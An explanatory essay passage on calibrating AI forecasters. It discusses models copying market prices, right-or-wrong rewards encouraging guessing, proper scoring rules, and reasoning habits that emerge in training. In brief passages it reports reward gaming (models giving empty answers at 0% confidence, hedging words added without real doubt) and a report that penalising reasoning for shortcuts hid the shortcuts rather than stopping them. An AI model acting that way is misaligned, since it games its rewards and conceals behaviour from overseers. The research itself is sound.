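Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts and found that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better on market questions than they would have by submitting the price from the prompt. ForecastBench's baseline models averaged 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it, while the price itself would have scored 70.9.

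Cassi and the superforecasters were among the exceptions that beat the market in Dominus's analysis, although neither result would be significant after correcting for testing 527 forecasters at once. The superforecasters had seen market prices too, so access to prices doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair. But only 57 of their market questions had resolved, which is a small sample for ranking them against anyone.

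Newer contests don't use the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the same questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance, though professionals still took the top four individual places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close.

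## Training rewards and honest confidence

The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models usually scores only their answers, whereas forecasting contests score their probabilities. In the standard method, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model that blames a nightly crash on a backup earns the same reward whether it states 60% or 100% confidence, so training doesn't reward it for reporting doubt.

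Right-or-wrong grading gives a model a reason to guess. "I don't know" scores 0, while an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that declining is never the best reply under this grading, whatever the model believes. They blame public tests as well as training, because developers want models that score well on those tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

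They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, apparently a slip). If a model is 70% sure, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline to answer. The rule discourages wild guesses, but it doesn't reward a model for showing whether it is 76% or 99% sure.

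### What right-or-wrong training does to confidence

A reward for guessing need not produce overconfidence, because a model could guess at every question and still honestly report 5% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured what happens in practice by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions.

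When the model was trained with a reward for correctness alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of its confident answers were right. But it stated at least 90% confidence almost every time, and its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). On six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

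Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that right-or-wrong training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 88% to above 98%. Those figures seem to come from token probabilities, not stated confidence. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence on five mathematics tests, ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 over training while accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. But AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so the model's stated confidence became less informative. When Damani and colleagues trained their model on mathematics instead, its accuracy on unfamiliar tests rose by less, from 47.8% to 52.5%, and its ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

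Ma and colleagues argue that the reward pushes a model to put all its probability on a single correct trace. But a model that divides its probability among several correct traces gets the same reward, so a model can lose its variety under this reward but doesn't have to.

### A reward for honest confidence

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score by stating p. Some penalties that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its penalty is the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0. If it states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it states 100%, its average penalty is only 0.30, so it scores better by exaggerating its confidence.

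Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, removes this advantage. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error from the reward for correctness:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Call the stated confidence q and the true chance of being right p:

1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)².
2. A wrong answer earns −q².
3. The expected reward is p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q², which simplifies to 2pq − q².
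4. This is the same as p² − (q − p)².

A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Understating its confidence also lowers the reward, to 0.45 if it states 50%. When the model states its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

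The reward needs both the correctness term and the squared-error penalty. With the penalty alone, an answer given with an honest 70% confidence would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0. When Damani and colleagues applied such a reward to the whole output, the model learnt to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

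Some proper rules also fail when combined with a reward for correctness. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If it replaced the squared error, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn an average of −0.31 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. In an artificial guessing game where the model was usually unsure, training with this reward led it to give an invalid answer nearly every time, while the squared-error version got 34.4% right. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, where the log version was only slightly less accurate.

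### Effects on accuracy and calibration

These are Damani and colleagues' main results for the model trained on HotpotQA:

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

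The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. A version trained on mathematics lost less accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%), and its ECE on mathematics was 0.10 instead of 0.26. But the models still had a large calibration error on unfamiliar tests, and they sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The benefit also varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with the combined reward and 0.36 with correctness alone.

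Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward that gave half a point for "I don't know". When they later told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31. One would expect this, because such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward reduced accuracy more. Their model got 32.8% right on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0% for a model that was also asked to state its confidence but was trained on correctness alone. However, the combined reward did better on three of the five mathematics tests, and the average loss was only 0.9 points. The losses were mostly on the two small AIME exams and on difficult programming problems.

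The formula suggests one reason why accuracy might suffer on hard questions. For a model with honest confidence, the expected combined reward is p², where p is the chance of success. Raising p from 10% to 20% therefore adds 0.10 to the expected correctness reward but only 0.03 to the combined one. Training methods that rescale the rewards for each question would weaken this effect.

Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, making right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, so training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. They therefore used the correctness reward to adjust only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward to adjust only the stated confidence. Average accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for the combined reward, and ECE was similar (0.128 and 0.139).

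Their confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the result of one attempt with the average over several attempts. If the two parts have equal weight and the model is right 70% of the time but can't tell which attempts are right, the target is 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. The model then does best by always stating 85%, rather than its true accuracy of 70%. The good results show that separating the rewards can work, but they don't show that the model earns the most reward by stating its confidence honestly.

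Even a proper scoring rule only gives a model an incentive to state honest confidence, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) emphasises. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the model tries, so a model that never states 35% confidence can't learn that 35% would score better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed bunched around certain values throughout such training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that right and wrong answers often received the same few confidence values. Damani and colleagues' model used a wide range of values on HotpotQA, so bunching isn't inevitable. One proposed remedy is to train the model on examples covering the whole range before reinforcement learning begins.

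### Five scoring rules for forecasters

When a model forecasts a yes-or-no event, the probability is the answer, so the model can't improve its score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and assigning it low confidence. A proper scoring rule can then serve as the entire reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rules. Tetlock, who ran the long study of human experts, is a co-author.

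They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on another 965. All five scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but they penalise errors differently. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% is slightly worse than one of 10% under the Brier score (0.98 against 0.81), but twice as bad under the log score (4.6 against 2.3). The spherical score, like the Brier score, changes fairly smoothly over the whole range of probabilities. One of the two beta scores emphasises errors at low probabilities, and the other emphasises errors near 50%.

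| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Four of the five rules cut ECE by about half or more, while AUROC improved only a little. The models mainly learnt to set their probabilities at the right level. Turtel and colleagues' statistical breakdown supports this, because reducing systematic bias gave the largest estimated gain under every rule. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model.

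The table comes from one training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance. When the researchers trained three models with each of the log and Brier rules, the Brier rule's lead in discrimination disappeared, and both rules averaged an AUROC of 0.740. The log rule kept its lead in calibration, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, but its worst run was worse calibrated than the best Brier run. The choice between these two rules therefore seems to matter much less than using one of them.

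None of the rewards depended on the trace, yet outputs averaged more than seven times as long with one beta rule as with the spherical rule. The rule with the longest outputs also had the worst calibration of the five. These results show that a reward for the final probability can also change the reasoning, but with one run per rule, they don't show that length caused the poor calibration.

### Reasoning habits that no one rewarded

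Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) examined such changes in more detail in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*. They trained the same model with the log score on 4,972 questions about whether a monthly index of supply disruption would jump for a given country or product. The prompt contained the index's recent values and relevant news. The reward depended only on the forecast and the outcome.

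Another language model then checked for six habits in the traces on 452 later questions:

| Habit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a base rate | 9% | 50% |
| Revises an intermediate estimate | 33% | 100% |
| Uses an explicit forecasting model | 25% | 96% |
| Treats the index as a statistical process | 48% | 100% |
| Links particular evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
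| Combines several factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |

Rewarding outcomes can evidently produce fox-like habits without anyone asking for them, much as conversational behaviour emerged when Kim and colleagues rewarded correct answers. The forecasts also improved, with the Brier score falling from 0.143 to 0.079 and expected calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053.

It is less clear whether the habits caused the improvement. Always forecasting the average rate from the training data would have scored 0.095, so about three-quarters of the gain in Brier score could have been achieved without reading any news. The rest probably reflects better discrimination. Among the 10% of forecasts with the highest probabilities, 35% were followed by a disruption, compared with 13% before training. The researchers didn't test whether removing a habit from the trace would make the forecast worse.

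The automated check also recorded only whether a habit was present, not whether the model used it well. In the paper's example about waste products, the untrained model writes a short argument and answers 20%. The trained model calculates 35% if the latest upward trend continues and 16% if there is no trend. It then moves from "around 0.3" to "0.25-0.3" and back to 0.30. This counts as revising an estimate, though the revisions hardly change it. The final answer is also further from the training average of 15% than the untrained model's answer.

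### Whether to reward the style itself

Developers could reward a trace directly for comparing hypotheses or expressing doubt. One argument for this is that an outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached by careful comparison. Guessing should score lower over many questions, but on hard problems a model may rarely succeed by any method. Rewarding the comparison would provide feedback even when the answer is wrong.

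Readers also need specific alternatives to check, and a calibrated confidence score alone doesn't provide them. Directly rewarding features of a trace can improve answers. Liang and colleagues did this in mathematics by rewarding rival answers and changes of approach.

The main objection is that a model may learn to express doubt without being any less certain. If each "maybe" earned 0.1 points, a model could raise its reward by adding the word without changing its answer or its confidence. Under the squared-error reward, an extra "maybe" earns nothing unless it leads to a better answer or a more accurate probability. A judge that looks for real comparisons would be harder to fool than a word count, but a model could still settle on the backup first and then write a convincing comparison of four causes.

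Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can also hide what a reader most needs to see. Google reported in October 2026 that a training run had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but there was no clear evidence that it took fewer.

Damani and colleagues had a model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. In mathematics, the confidence figures became much better calibrated, but the analyses remained generic and rarely referred to particular steps of the solution, even though training did not reward style. On HotpotQA, telling the trained model to skip the analysis raised its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward for honest confidence therefore improved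 calibration more than the written analysis did.

Teaching a model to write better uncertainty analyses may still be worthwhile. Before the reward training in mathematics, Damani and colleagues gave one version of the model 500 examples of such analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.78, versus 0.67 without the examples. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tests was 7 percentage points lower, mostly because it put stray numbers where the answer belonged. A one-line warning in the prompt recovered most of that loss.

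This evidence favours rewarding claims that can turn out to be wrong over rewarding tentative language. *RL-ARC* (2026) is a step towards this, using the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. Puri and colleagues apply the idea to rival hypotheses with a model that writes one trace and lists three different answers, each with a confidence. The model earns a point for each correct answer, minus the average squared error of the three confidences, so it gains nothing by describing a rival at length or calling it plausible.

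On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the trained model's lists contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. The ECE of its first choice was only 0.01. But on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, that ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, leaving none for answers it hadn't listed, even though the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time.
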